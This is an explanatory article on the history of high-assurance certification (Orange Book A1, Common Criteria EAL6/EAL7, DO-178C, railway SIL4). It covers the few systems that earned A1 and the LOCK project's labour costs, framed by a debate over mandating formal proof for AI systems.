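# The Track Record of Certification Regimes for Formal High Assurance

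## What the top certification levels require

In high-assurance certification, an outside authority examines a computer system against a published standard and grades the strength of the evidence for trusting it. Since the 1980s, governments and industry bodies have run several such schemes for systems whose failure could leak state secrets or kill people. The US Defense Department issued the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book. The Common Criteria, an international security standard (ISO/IEC 15408), replaced it and its European counterparts. DO-178C covers aircraft software, and European railway standards rate software by safety integrity level (SIL). The top grades are class A1 in the Orange Book, evaluation assurance levels 6 and 7 (EAL6 and EAL7) in the Common Criteria, Level A in DO-178C and SIL4 on the railways. Some of these grades require a mathematical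 proof about the system, while others require comparably strict testing and review.

Advocates of formally verified AI cite this history as evidence that an authority can require proof for certification and that engineers can deliver it. Critics point out that few products reached the levels that required proof, that the work was expensive, and that the proofs covered systems far smaller and easier to specify than an AI model.

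In this field, assurance means the grounds for believing that a system does what its makers claim, as distinct from the functions it offers. Formal methods are ways of specifying and analysing a system in mathematical notation, so that people can prove claims about it or have a machine check them.

### Who certifies, and against what

The Defense Department published the Orange Book on 15 August 1983 and adopted a lightly revised version as a departmental standard in December 1985, according to the Federation of American Scientists' page *The Rainbow Books*. A directive then required its use throughout the department. Government staff at the National Computer Security Center evaluated each product and assigned it a class, from D at the bottom to A1 at the top, according to the National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991).

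The Common Criteria divide the work among more parties. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) describes the steps. A vendor writes a security target, which specifies the product and lists the requirements it claims to meet. These requirements often come from a protection profile, a template for that kind of product. An accredited independent laboratory checks the claims, and a national body issues the certificate. The certificate covers only the target of evaluation, the exact part and version of the product that the laboratory examined. The process takes months or years and can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Janovsky and colleagues collected the records of 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates.

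Other governments do not have to accept certificates at the upper levels. Barrat-Gély, Courrège and Culat (2013), in *Technical Analysis of Available Assurance Techniques*, a report for a European project on secure virtualisation, found that the worldwide recognition agreement stopped at EAL4. A European agreement went higher only for smart cards and for hardware protected by a tamper-detecting enclosure. An EAL7 certificate for an operating system kernel therefore had the backing of only one national body above EAL4.

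Aviation regulators approve software as part of approving an aircraft or a piece of equipment. *AMC 20-115D* (2017), the guidance on aircraft software from the European regulator, EASA, describes DO-178C as "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of compliance. An applicant may use another means if it gives an equivalent level of software safety and EASA approves it. The US Federal Aviation Administration has a matching document. The aircraft's safety assessment sets the software's level according to the severity of the failures the software could cause, with Level A for catastrophic failures.

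Railway suppliers work to standards from CENELEC, the European committee for electrotechnical standardisation, and an assessor judges whether they have applied them correctly. EN 50128 was the relevant standard for most systems now in service. CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), numbered EN 50716, supersedes it. National bodies have phased out the old standard slowly. The Slovak edition, ÚNMS SR's *Railway Applications* (2024), set 30 October 2026 as the withdrawal date for EN 50128.

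### Why assurance has its own scale

An assurance rating measures the evidence that a product is secure, so two products with the same functions can receive different ratings. The National Research Council gave the example of two identical products, one built by vetted staff in a guarded facility with detailed design documents, and the other built in an ordinary office without such documents. The second may be just as secure, but an evaluator would have less reason to believe it is and would give it a much lower rating.

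The Orange Book's summary, reproduced by the National Research Council, describes class A1 systems as functionally equivalent to those in class B3, one step down. A vendor who moved from B3 to A1 added no security features. The additional work went into formal specification, verification, and tighter control over how the developer changed and shipped the system.

The Orange Book tied each assurance grade to a fixed list of functions, and the National Research Council weighed that approach against rating functions and assurance separately. A few combined ratings are easy for buyers to ask for, give evaluators practice on similar products, and let vendors spread development costs over more customers. But they give no credit to a vendor whose product suits a bank better than an army. Separate ratings fix that problem, but they let a vendor earn a high assurance grade for a badly chosen set of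 functions, such as elaborate access control with no audit log. The Common Criteria rates assurance separately, so an EAL number indicates how closely evaluators examined a product, and a buyer has to read the security target to find out what they examined.

### A worked example: the door lock controller

Suppose a firm builds a controller for the door of a chemical store. It receives signals from a badge reader, a fire alarm and a one-second clock, and its only output drives a bolt. The owner wants the bolt open only within five seconds of a valid badge, or while the alarm is sounding. The controller keeps three values:

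- *b*, the bolt, which is open or shut
- *n*, the seconds left from the last valid badge, from 0 to 5
- *a*, the alarm, which is 1 when sounding and 0 otherwise

A specification is the statement of what a system must do, against which someone can run a proof or a test. Here it is one rule that must hold at all times:

*If b = open, then n > 0 or a = 1.*

The design starts with the bolt shut and *n* and *a* at 0, and then lays down what each event does:

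- Valid badge: set *n* to 5 and open the bolt.
- Clock tick: if *n* is above 0, subtract 1. If that brings *n* to 0 while *a* = 0, shut the bolt.
- Alarm starts: set *a* to 1 and open the bolt.
- Alarm stops: set *a* to 0. If *n* = 0, shut the bolt.

A **design proof** shows that a system's formal specification or design satisfies a stated policy. For the lock, the engineer checks that the rule holds at the start and that every event preserves it. The bolt starts shut, so the rule holds. A valid badge sets *n* to 5, and the start of an alarm sets *a* to 1, so the rule allows the bolt to be open after either event. A tick that leaves *n* at 0 with no alarm shuts the bolt if it is open. When the alarm stops, either *n* is still above 0 or the bolt shuts. By induction, the rule holds after any sequence of events, however long, whereas a tester could try only some of the sequences.

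The exercise is useful when the design is wrong. If the designer forgot the last sentence, which shuts the bolt when the alarm stops, a false alarm at night would leave the bolt open with *n* = 0 and *a* = 0. No later tick would shut it, because a tick shuts the bolt only when *n* falls to 0, so the store would stay open until the next visitor came and went. Anyone attempting the proof would get stuck at that state.

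The firm then writes the program. The programmer stores *n* in a single byte, and the tick routine subtracts 1 without first checking whether *n* is already 0. A byte cannot hold −1, so 0 becomes 255, and an idle controller now holds minutes of credit that did not come from a badge. After the next false alarm, *n* is above 0, so the program leaves the bolt open for up to four minutes. The design proof is still correct, because it covered the design, which never had this fault.

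A **code proof** shows that the program itself satisfies its specification. For each routine, the engineer proves that if the variables match a legal state of the design before the routine runs, they match the state the design prescribes after it runs. Each of these statements is called a proof obligation. The one for the tick routine fails at *n* = 0, so the firm would find the bug when it attempted the proof.

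Even a complete proof of the code does not cover the physical door. In the proof, *b* is a value in memory, but the steel bolt can jam. A short circuit on the alarm line would hold *a* at 1 permanently and keep the bolt open, even though every theorem still held. A thief could get in with a stolen badge, because the badge is still valid. The rule itself may also be wrong. A controller that never opens the bolt satisfies the rule, but could kill someone in a fire. The owner never specified when the door *must* open, and no proof of this specification would reveal that omission.

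According to the National Research Council, closing the technical part of this gap would involve proving that the top-level specification matches the policy, that the source code matches the specification, and that the compiler's output matches the source code, then continuing down into the firmware and hardware logic. In 1991 its committee judged this beyond the state of the art. The committee considered this a large part of the reason evaluators relied on indirect evidence such as documentation and good development practice.

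### What each level demands

None of the top grades would have obliged the firm to prove its tick routine correct.

| Top level | Formal work | Evidence about the program code | Standing of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange Book A1 | Formal model of the security policy; formal top-level specification, with a demonstration that it agrees with the model | Mapping from specification to source code, by hand or otherwise; testing | Required: design proof |
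| Common Criteria EAL6 | Formal model of selected security policies, with proof; semi-formal specification and design | Complete mapping from design to code; testing; attempts to break in | Required: proof about the policy model |
| Common Criteria EAL7 | As EAL6, plus a formal functional specification and a formal high-level design | As EAL6, with deeper testing and complete independent confirmation of the developer's tests | Required: proof about the policy model, with formal correspondence to the design |
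| DO-178C Level A | None | Reviews, analyses and tests that meet every objective for the level | Accepted, under the supplement DO-333 |
| Railway SIL4 (EN 50128, now EN 50716) | None mandatory; formal proof "highly recommended" | Mandatory dynamic testing, with a measure of test coverage and either static analysis or formal proof | Accepted |

Class A1 added a formal top-level specification to the formal security policy model already required at B2, two classes below. This specification was a mathematical description of the operations at the boundary of the system's trusted core, including their exceptions, error messages and effects. Developers had to show that it agreed with the policy model, using a mix of formal and informal techniques. They also had to use formal methods to search for covert channels, which are paths that leak information through side effects not meant for communication.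 Evaluators testing the finished system could pass it only if they found no design flaws and no more than a few correctable coding flaws. Developers had to map the specification to the source code, but they did not have to prove that the code matched it. The drafters left proof of source code to a higher class, which was never created. They noted that such proof had been difficult for operating systems and had succeeded only where the lowest-level specification was close to the code.

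**EAL6 and EAL7.** Common Criteria (2022) defines all seven levels, and ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026) is a newer edition of the same part. At EAL6 the developer supplies a formal model of "select" security policies, while the functional specification and design need only be semi-formal. Barrat-Gély and colleagues explain that semi-formal means a standardised format with a well-defined syntax, such as flow charts or pseudo-code. At EAL7 the developer adds formal versions of the functional specification and high-level design. The two levels have identical requirements for resistance to attack and for mapping the design to the code. EAL7 therefore gives a buyer more reason to trust the design and more thorough testing, but it does not provide a proof of the program.

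The word "select" matters because it lets the developer choose which security objectives to model. DCSSI, then the French certification body, explained how it handled this choice in *Target of evaluation's security policies formal modelling* (2008). The developer must prove that the modelled product cannot reach an insecure state, meaning one that breaches the chosen objectives. Version 3.1 of the Common Criteria gave evaluators no basis for objecting to the choice, but DCSSI had them object anyway. The laboratory draws up an ideal list of properties and compares it with what the developer modelled, and DCSSI arbitrates. DCSSI may accept less than the laboratory wants, and may even consider what the modelling costs the developer, if the developer commits to doing better next time.

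The French rules also deal with the gap between model and product. DCSSI calls anything a proof uses without proving it a "hypothesis", and the developer has to list the hypotheses, justify them and show that they do not contradict one another. For the door lock, one hypothesis would be that the alarm line works. The evaluator reruns the proofs with the developer's own tools. But the link from the model back to the informal security target is a written argument that the evaluator has to judge, so an EAL6 certificate depends on expert opinion as well as machine-checkable proofs.

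In 2013, Barrat-Gély and colleagues compared the levels component by component. For four of the components that separate EAL7 from EAL6, including the formal specification and the formal design, they found no guidance for evaluators in either the common documents or the German and French national ones. The common guidance extended up to EAL5, and the national guidance filled the gaps at EAL6. The official method told evaluators to consult their national scheme, so two countries could in principle have required different amounts of work for the same grade.

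For DO-178C Level A software, EASA expects the applicant to satisfy every objective the standard sets for that level. The applicant must also apply DO-333, the supplement that adapts those objectives to formal methods, but only if they use such methods.

**SIL4.** EN 50716 grades each technique for each integrity level, and the grade for formal proof at SIL3 and SIL4 is "highly recommended". The phrase has a precise meaning in CENELEC's text: a supplier who leaves the technique out must record the reasons for using something else. The text also lists approved combinations, which the assessor has to accept as valid. For checking software components at SIL4 there are two:

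- formal proof, dynamic testing and test coverage
- static analysis, dynamic testing and test coverage

A supplier may use proof in place of static analysis, which means inspecting code without running it, by tracing its control and data flow or by design review. The supplier may also skip proof altogether, but dynamic testing is mandatory. For modelling, the supplier must choose at least one of ten highly recommended techniques, which include formal methods but also data flow diagrams. The older EN 50128 also rated formal methods as highly recommended at SIL3 and SIL4 without making them mandatory. The new text gives each technique the same grade at SIL3 and SIL4, so its rules on proof are no stricter at the highest level than at the level below.

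The same standard lists artificial intelligence and machine learning among the techniques for software architecture. CENELEC rates them "not recommended" from SIL1 to SIL4, which allows their use only with a recorded rationale. A working group is preparing an amendment, and the notice published by the Estonian standards body (EVS, 2026) proposes guidance on AI in areas that are not safety-critical.

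### Required, accepted and voluntary proof

Proof is *required* when no product can earn the grade without it, as was the case for A1, EAL6 and EAL7. It is *accepted* when the certifier will count it as evidence but will also grant the grade on other evidence, as at Level A and SIL4. It is *voluntary* when the developer's certificate did not require it. A railway supplier who proves SIL4 software correct does so voluntarily, and the scheme accepts the proof as evidence. A vendor who proves the code of an EAL7 product has added a voluntary proof to the one the grade requires.

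Only the Orange Book and the Common Criteria, then, tested a mandate for proof. Aviation's record is evidence about whether strict testing and review can produce dependable software without proof, and rail's is evidence about whether proof helps engineers who want to use it. An excellent service record for a proved train controller would be weak evidence that requiring proof from every supplier would work, because suppliers choose proof where it suits the problem, and a mandate would also cover cases where it does not.

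The two security schemes mandated formal verification only for policies and designs. Janovsky and colleagues point to earlier research on this same oddity in the Common Criteria, whose high levels require formal verification of the specification but not of the implementation. No grade in the table has ever made a code proof compulsory, so there is no direct record of what such a rule would do.

The proof requirements also applied only when a vendor, or a customer with enough buying power, wanted the grade. The Defense Department required its offices to use the Orange Book, but a vendor who disliked the terms of A1 could aim for a lower class such as B2 or stay out of the market. Common Criteria describes EAL6 as a level for "premium" products that protect assets valuable enough to justify the additional cost, and EAL4 as the highest level likely to be economical for an existing product line.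 A law that barred unproved AI systems from sale would be stricter than either scheme was for vendors in general, because developers could not settle for a lower grade.

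## The Orange Book's class A1 and the systems that reached it

### The multilevel security problem

*The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) traces class A1 back to requests like one from the US Air Force's Military Airlift Command, which was about to receive new shared mainframes around 1970. Most of the command's cargo and passenger traffic was unclassified, but it occasionally flew classified missions with the same aircraft and crews, and many of the people who would use the computers had no security clearance. Agencies had been running classified jobs on machines in locked vaults, but a time-sharing system held several people's programs and data in memory at once, so its operating system had to keep secret files from uncleared users at other terminals. Security engineers call this the multilevel security problem.

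A panel of experts under Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation reported in 1970 that existing technology could not safely mix classified data with uncleared users. A second panel, which the consultant James Anderson led for the Air Force in 1972, estimated that the lack of secure systems cost $100 million a year. According to MacKenzie and Pottinger's *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (1997), the second panel also noted that "tiger teams" assigned to break into existing systems had always succeeded. Schaefer recalls in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that "repaired" systems were easier to break into the next time, because the patches usually introduced new flaws.

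Anderson's panel proposed a *reference monitor*, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data. It had to meet three requirements:

- No program can tamper with it.
- The system invokes it on every access, without exception.
- It is small enough for analysts to examine and test completely.

The software that does this job is called a *security kernel*. If it works, even an enemy who wrote the rest of the operating system could not leak a secret. The third requirement made proof seem possible, since nobody expected to prove a whole operating system correct. An early demonstration kernel had only about 1,000 instructions.

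### The Bell-LaPadula rules

A proof also needs a definition of "secure". David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of the MITRE Corporation, a government-funded research contractor, supplied one in the early 1970s. Number the levels from 0 (Unclassified) through 1 (Confidential) and 2 (Secret) to 3 (Top Secret). The model then has two main rules:

- **No read up.** A program may read a file only if the clearance of the user running it is at least as high as the file's level.
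- **No write down.** A program that has one file open for reading may write to another only if the second file's level is at least as high as the first's.

Suppose a major with Top Secret clearance keeps a war plan (level 3) on the same computer as the canteen menu (level 0). A clerk without clearance asks to read the plan, and the kernel refuses under the first rule because 0 is less than 3. The clerk then writes a useful spelling checker with a hidden routine that copies whatever it reads into the menu, and the major runs it on the plan. The program now has the major's clearance, so the first rule allows it to read the plan. When the hidden routine tries to write to the menu, the kernel refuses under the second rule because the menu's level is lower than the plan's. Without the second rule, the clerk could have read the plan by opening the menu.

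The spelling checker is a Trojan horse, a program that does its visible job while secretly doing something else. The second rule stops it without anyone having to inspect the program.

Bell and LaPadula also proved that if a system starts in a secure state and every change of state respects the rules, the system stays secure. The proof uses the same induction as the door lock proof. Their policy model was the dominant one when the Orange Book called for design proofs.

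Real systems needed some programs that broke the rules. A print spooler, for example, has to read Top Secret files and also write Unclassified ones to a printer queue, which the second rule forbids. Designers exempted such programs as "trusted subjects" and then had to verify each of them as well as the kernel.

In 1985, John McLean of the US Naval Research Laboratory challenged the theorem itself with "System Z", a hypothetical system that responds to any request by lowering every user and file to the lowest security level. Every read and write then obeys both rules, so McLean argued that a system that protects nothing would be secure by Bell and LaPadula's theorem. MacKenzie and Pottinger say it is controversial whether this refutes the model. The example does show how much a design proof depends on the definition of security chosen beforehand.

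### Covert channels

The rules govern reading and writing files, but programs can pass information by other means, as an example from MacKenzie and Pottinger shows. Most multiuser systems stop one program from changing a file while another is reading it. A Trojan horse with access to Top Secret data can therefore open an unclassified file to signal a 1 and leave it closed to signal a 0. An uncleared program reads each bit by trying to write to the file and noting whether the system refuses. Both programs obey the rules, and at ten attempts a second they could pass a 100-character message in about 80 seconds.

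This is a storage channel. In a timing channel, the first program signals by changing how long the second waits, for instance by occupying the processor until a chosen moment.

Engineers found that they could not remove every covert channel. Programs on a shared computer compete for its processor, disks and memory, and giving each program the illusion of its own copy often slowed the system badly. The designers of one influential kernel settled for reducing the channels to "acceptable bandwidths". According to Schaefer, the processes that allocate a system's resources could always leak information, even when programmers implemented them exactly as specified. This was one reason specialists began calling such systems "trusted" instead of "secure".

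### Why A1 stopped at the design

The first public draft of the Orange Book, in May 1982, included the higher class planned for code proof as A2, "Verified Implementation". The draft listed real systems as candidates for most classes but none for A2. Schaefer, chief scientist of the centre that wrote the criteria, says the drafters removed A2 in early 1983 because it was beyond the state of the art. They would have had to redefine the class anyway if code proof ever became practical.

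The available evidence supported them. The best benchmark was the Encrypted Packet Interface, a program of just over 4,000 lines whose developers completed a code proof. Highly trained specialists had verified perhaps 2 to 6 lines per working day, and there were probably fewer than 200 such specialists. SCOMP, the first system to earn an A1 rating, had about 20,000 lines of security-critical code. At the same pace, with 220 working days a year, a code proof would have taken 15 to 45 person-years. A proof of the nearly 50,000 statements in Digital Equipment Corporation's VAX kernel would have taken roughly 40 to 110. These estimates are optimistic because they assume that the work gets no harder as programs grow.

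Larger attempts had stalled. A team at the University of California, Los Angeles, verified 35 to 40 percent of a kernel and never finished. SRI International, a research institute, spent seven years on a "Provably Secure Operating System" and then suggested that "Provably" might be read as "potentially".

Robert Boyer and J. Strother Moore, who had built one of the leading automated theorem provers, wrote in 1985 that a program with a verified design deserves no trust until someone shows that the running program implements that design. They particularly distrusted projects in which one team wrote the code while another independently wrote the specification. They called this a "travesty of mathematical proof" and complained that the Defense Department had authorised it in an official standard.

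Peter Neumann of SRI replied that proving everything from the hardware up was unrealistic, because the vendor would be three or four versions further on by the time an evaluator had finished with a system. He added that a code proof was irrelevant if the specification was wrong, so he wanted to begin where the most serious errors were likely to be. In this view, the main purpose of attempting a proof was to find design flaws.

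The experience of the System Development Corporation, a defence contractor, supported both arguments. Its first specialists wrote formal specifications for programmers who could not read them. It then brought in mathematicians, but the code was finished before the specification, and the mathematicians derived the specification from it. This was the failure Boyer and Moore had described. On a later project, Blacker, the company taught the programmers the formal notation and had the verification team review design documents and code. That team found problems early, as Neumann would have hoped. But the benefit came from people comparing the code with the specification by hand, which a design proof does not do.

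The proceedings of the National Bureau of Standards/National Computer Security Center's *11th National Computer Security Conference* (1988) include a panel titled "How Soon for Code Level Verification".

### The systems

According to *tpep procedures* (2023), a description of the evaluation programme, a product received the highest class for which it met every requirement. Schaefer says that KVM/370, a security kernel for IBM mainframes, satisfied the architecture and verification requirements for A1. It would still have received a D, the lowest grade, because it could not detect how individual users shared files inside its virtual machines.

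Four systems reached A1, and a fifth came close:

| System | Developer | Purpose | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCOMP | Honeywell | Communications processor with a Unix-like operating system | Rated A1 in 1985 |
| Blacker | System Development Corporation | Devices to secure the Defense Data Network | Begun in 1984, rated A1 in 1991 |
| MLS LAN | Boeing | Local network for data at several classification levels | Rated A1 in the 1990s |
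| GEMSOS | Gemini Computers | General-purpose kernel, evaluated as part of a network processor | Rated A1 in 1994 |
| VAX security kernel | Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) | Separate virtual machines on one VAX computer | Cancelled in 1990 without a rating |

Lipner's table of Orange Book evaluations from 1984 to 1998 also has four at A1, out of 76. The other 72 were 5 at B3, 6 at B2, 28 at B1, 32 at C2 and 1 at C1. The match at A1 may be a coincidence, because Lipner counted evaluations, so a new version of a product could appear twice. The underlying list also covered commercial products, whereas Blacker was built for a military network, so the table may omit it. If it does, one of the other three systems must account for two entries.

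**SCOMP** began as a secure front end for Multics, a time-sharing system that the Air Force hoped to rebuild around a kernel. The Air Force dropped that project in 1976, but Honeywell kept developing the front end and gave it its own operating system. The approved verification tools were slow and could not process the whole specification, so the team did much of the analysis by hand. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 SCOMPs and never broke even. When it planned a successor on newer hardware, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5 percent over a B3 rating. Honeywell did no more formal work on the product and aimed for B3.

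**Blacker** went through five years of detailed evaluation. The developers wrote and proved each specification about three times, on average, before it had the right level of detail. The proof did not cover the encryption functions, an important omission in a device for protecting a network. The team had no practical example of a formal specification for encryption to follow, and concluded that including one would exceed both the A1 requirements and the state of the art.

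**GEMSOS** also took a long time. Gemini Computers presented a paper on its "Class A1 technology" at the 1988 conference, but the number of the system's evaluation report is dated 1994. The designers wanted a kernel that other companies could build into many products. It relied on features of Intel's processors that separate memory into segments and rank programs by privilege. Boeing's **MLS LAN** was also a network product, so three of the four A1 systems were at least partly built for networks, although the Orange Book was written with stand-alone computers in mind.

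DEC's **VAX security kernel** was the most ambitious attempt by a major vendor to reach class A1. *A VMM Security Kernel for the VAX Architecture* (Karger, Zurko and colleagues, 1990) describes a kernel that divided one computer into several virtual ones, each running an ordinary DEC operating system. DEC had considered a more conventional kernel that would imitate VMS, its main operating system, but that would have cost about as much as developing VMS itself. By 1990 the developers were doing all their programming on a system running the kernel, with about 40 engineers and managers logged in on a typical day. They kept the development machine in a locked cage inside a locked laboratory.

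DEC conceived the project in 1981 and had a working prototype by 1984, but full external field tests began only in late 1989. The tests succeeded, and the developers believed the kernel could earn an A1 rating, although they had not finished its top-level formal specification. By then the VAX models it ran on were old and slow for their price. To save time, DEC had also left out support for Ethernet, the standard way to connect office computers. Lipner, the responsible manager, cancelled the project in 1990 because he judged the market too small, though some colleagues thought there were enough potential customers.

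### Why so few

In the late 1970s Stephen Walker, a Defense Department official, changed the government's strategy. Earlier planners had assumed the government would order secure systems from contractors. Walker wanted vendors to build security into their normal products and sell them to anyone, with the government only grading the results. Class A1 therefore depended on a market. The Orange Book assumed vendors would start at C2, move up to B1 and then begin the serious work at B2 and above.

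That did not happen, and in the late 1980s the National Computer Security Center promoted a more modest goal under the slogan "C2 by '92". A 1987 policy required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems. Evaluations rose sharply, though rather late, with 17 in 1994 and 11 in 1995. Lipner thinks the policy worked almost by default. Most vendors had their standard operating systems evaluated at C2, so government customers could hardly buy anything else.

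One explanation for the shortage of A1 systems is that evaluation was slow. Schaefer describes rulings on the meaning of a single requirement that took weeks, months or even years, and "criteria creep", in which each ruling added new demands. Some vendors gave up because their hardware had become obsolete while they waited. But dozens of C2 products earned ratings through the same system. Slow evaluation probably did more damage at the top of the scale, where products took longer to build and evaluators had less guidance on when to stop.

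**Export controls** applied mainly to the upper classes. MacKenzie and Pottinger quote a description of the restrictions on B3 and A1 operating systems as "extremely onerous" and likely to interfere even with sales to close NATO allies. They give the restrictions as part of DEC's reason for cancelling. Export controls can hardly explain why the US government, the customer A1 was meant for, bought so little.

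Procurement explains more of that. A developer told MacKenzie and Pottinger that agencies would ask for strong security in their requests for proposals, then waive or dilute the requirement. According to Schaefer, when Multics was the only product rated B2, a procurement officer refused to let the Air Force specify B2, on the grounds that a requirement only one product could meet was anticompetitive. Agencies therefore could not create demand by requiring a class until several products met it, and vendors were reluctant to build those products without the demand. Other buyers asked for too much. Many contracts specified A1 for systems on which nearly every user was cleared for nearly everything, and at least one demanded A2, which did not exist.

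Buyers also disliked the security model. Commercial customers did not sort their data into military classifications, and banks worried more about someone altering a record than reading it. A system based on the Bell-LaPadula rules also proved almost unusable for military users in a Navy experiment with multilevel message handling. Schaefer admits that the Computer Security Center could not persuade its own director, or most of its office chiefs, to use the products it had rated.

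Honeywell's estimate comes closest to measuring what buyers would pay for proof, because A1 and B3 systems have the same functions. It implies that they would pay almost nothing, although it was one company's forecast about one product. The proof requirement cannot fully explain the weak demand, because classes B2 and B3 did not require a design proof and together account for only 11 of the 76 evaluations. Most buyers apparently did not want multilevel security enough to accept its restrictions, even without the added cost of A1 verification.

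The remaining causes reinforced one another in what MacKenzie and Pottinger call a vicious circle. Development and evaluation took years, so secure products were expensive and out of date when they reached the market. Buyers chose newer and cheaper systems, and low sales raised the price of secure ones further. DEC, for example, had plans to move the VAX kernel to newer machines and add the missing features, but did not believe that sales would ever repay the work.

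### Was class A1 a failure?

Lipner judges the Orange Book a failure if its purpose was to produce a rich supply of high-assurance systems. The criteria did lead vendors to add ordinary protections such as access controls, but Lipner suspects that this might have happened anyway, and thinks the Orange Book led researchers into "blind alleys" such as formal models of mandatory security. As the manager who cancelled the VAX kernel, Lipner has a personal interest in the view that there was never a market for such systems, but Honeywell's sales figures independently support it. Lipner also notes that evaluated products fared no better under attack than others, but that evidence concerns commercial products in the late 1990s, very few of which had been evaluated anywhere near A1.

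Schaefer defends the criteria more than the way the Center applied them. The drafters failed to define their terms, did not consult procurement officers, and treated every requirement as equally important, which Schaefer thinks may have left the programme with fewer A1 products. But Schaefer considers the Orange Book's few fixed classes better than the Common Criteria that followed, and regrets that hardly any commercial system now offers the protection of Multics or GEMSOS. Schaefer concedes that A1 stopped information from flowing between classification levels but did not confine it within a level. Without additional safeguards, a system with an A1 architecture could still be infected by worms and viruses arriving by e-mail.

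Roger Schell makes the strongest claim for the A1 approach. He was deputy director of the Computer Security Center, developed GEMSOS and later worked for Aesec, the company that sells it. Aesec's *Operating System Security Advantages of GEMSOS Security Kernel Over Other Kernels* (2017) cites his statement that at least half a dozen systems based on security kernels ran for years, even decades, against nation-state adversaries "without a single reported security patch". The count exceeds the number of A1 systems because it includes any operating system built on a security kernel.

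Outsiders cannot check this claim, which would be remarkable if confirmed. SCOMP had fewer than 30 buyers, and independent researchers have little opportunity to look for flaws in systems guarding military secrets or to publish what they find. The absence of reported patches may therefore reflect how few people examined the products. It is still some evidence in favour of the kernels, since intelligence services had good reason to attack them, but it comes from a vendor with a product to sell.

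Schell also argues that the cost should be judged over several products. He estimates that a high-assurance kernel takes 10 to 15 years and tens of millions of dollars to build and evaluate, but that a developer can then use it to deliver a new secure system in a couple of years. Aesec says that other companies have built GEMSOS into database and communications products. Reuse helps a vendor only if customers still want the kernel a decade after work begins, and DEC had concluded that they would not want its kernel by then.

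Some of the designs lasted. BAE Systems was still selling a descendant of SCOMP, called STOP-OS, in 2014. Aesec was marketing GEMSOS in 2017, although Lipner calls STOP-OS the only survivor. Boeing's Secure Network Server, a device for controlling traffic between networks, appears to continue the MLS LAN line. The US scheme certified it under the Common Criteria in 2007, according to the certificate database sec-certs. DEC's kernel never went on sale, but *Lessons from VAX/SVS for High-Assurance VM Systems* (Lipner, Jaeger and Zurko, 2012) draws on it two decades later for advice on designing and verifying virtual machine software.

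## What class A1 work cost and found on the LOCK project

Itemised figures on the cost of A1 work are rare. A detailed set survives from LOCK (Logical Coprocessing Kernel), a US government project that aimed to meet or exceed the A1 requirements but never received the rating. *Cost Profile of a Highly Assured, Secure Operating System* (Smith, 2001) sorts the project's labour records by type of work and compares them with the flaws each type found. Smith joined the project in the early 1990s and still worked for the company that built LOCK when he wrote the paper.

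### The system and its records

The National Computer Security Center started LOCK to push secure computing beyond existing practice. Honeywell won the contract in 1987 and two years later spun off the team as a new firm, Secure Computing Corporation. Development up to 1992 cost about $23 million.

LOCK was a multi-user computer that people used through text terminals. Its trusted software, the part that enforced the security rules, had 115,887 lines of code, almost six times as many as SCOMP's. Fewer than 1,000 of those lines ran in the processor's most privileged mode. A separate processor controlled whether a program could open a file and kept the audit log. Users worked in a version of Unix that ran outside the trusted software and was subject to its rules. In a standard benchmark, LOCK ran at about 97 percent of the speed of the hardware vendor's ordinary Unix system, above the government's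 target of 80 percent.

Government contracting rules required staff to record their hours against more than 318 tasks, and the Defense Contract Audit Agency audited the timekeeping system, so the hours are unusually reliable. Smith had to use judgement to group the tasks into categories, but senior project staff checked his choices and he reviewed them again three times between 1995 and 1999.

### What the team proved

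The team wrote its security policy in Gypsy, a specification language with its own theorem prover. The policy was based on noninterference, which means that the actions of users at a high security level must not affect what users at a lower level can see. This covers covert storage channels as well as ordinary reading and writing. The team then specified in Gypsy how every operation at the trusted software's interface should behave, and used the prover to show that the interface satisfied the policy.

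The proof covered the design but not the source code. The team had tried to write its lowest-level code specifications in Gypsy, but they became too complex for the tools of the late 1980s. A1 required staff to connect the proof with the program by comparing the specification with the code, but they completed the comparison only for the data structures and two of the system's services.

Even the design proof strained the tools. About 61 percent of the Gypsy text consisted of lemmas, intermediate statements that the prover needed but human readers did not. One mathematician ran three computers at once, each checking a different proof. Some people doubted that Gypsy's proof checking was sound, and the proofs were too long for anyone to recheck by hand. The team had more success with shorter proofs written for other mathematicians. These gave a better idea of why the design was secure, though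 a human reader might miss an error that a machine would catch.

The project also had trouble with the separation between programmers and verifiers, as earlier A1 work had. At first the two groups used different descriptions of the design and found it hard to work together. They solved this with a shared format that programmers could follow and verifiers could easily translate into Gypsy.

### The cost in labour

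Smith's figures separate the ordinary work from the additional work for high assurance:

| Part of the project | Ordinary hours | Added assurance hours | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted software | 64,448 | 37,581 | 58% |
| Disk encryption software | 19,490 | 6,582 | 34% |
| Unix layer | 18,250 | 0 | 0% |
| System engineering, integration and testing | 65,040 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 167,228 | 44,163 | 26% |

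The 37,581 hours of formal work break down as follows:

- 21,635 hours writing the formal specifications and lemmas
- 9,217 hours matching the specification to the code
- 6,729 hours on proofs, the upkeep of the proof tools and the analysis of covert channels

Dividing their total by the 64,448 hours of ordinary work on the trusted software gives the 58 percent increase. The encryption software had to satisfy separate government rules for military cryptography, which required detailed analysis and documents but no formal methods. When the 6,582 hours of assurance work on that software are included, high assurance added 26 percent to the whole programme, or 22 percent if the base also includes programme management and hardware work.

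Smith considers 58 percent somewhat too high, because some of the system engineering, integration and testing was also for the trusted software. The records do not show how much, but the formal work added at least 29 percent, which is the figure if all 65,040 of those hours went into the trusted software.

Other omissions make the effort look too small. The team matched only part of the code to its specification, and LOCK never went through an A1 evaluation, which took Blacker five years. The hours also don't reflect how hard it was to hire people for the work. Productive members of the formal team generally had a graduate degree, and leaders with experience of such projects were very rare.

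The formal work comes to about 21 person-years, at 220 eight-hour days a year. A code proof of LOCK's trusted software would have taken roughly 90 to 260 person-years at the pace of the Encrypted Packet Interface, compared with about 120 person-years for all the work in the table.

### The flaws found on LOCK

Smith also recorded which activities uncovered flaws in the multilevel security mechanisms. The last column below divides each activity's share of the flaws by its hours:

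| Activity | Hours | Share of multilevel security flaws found | Percentage points per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| System specifications | 14,866 | 21% | 1.4 |
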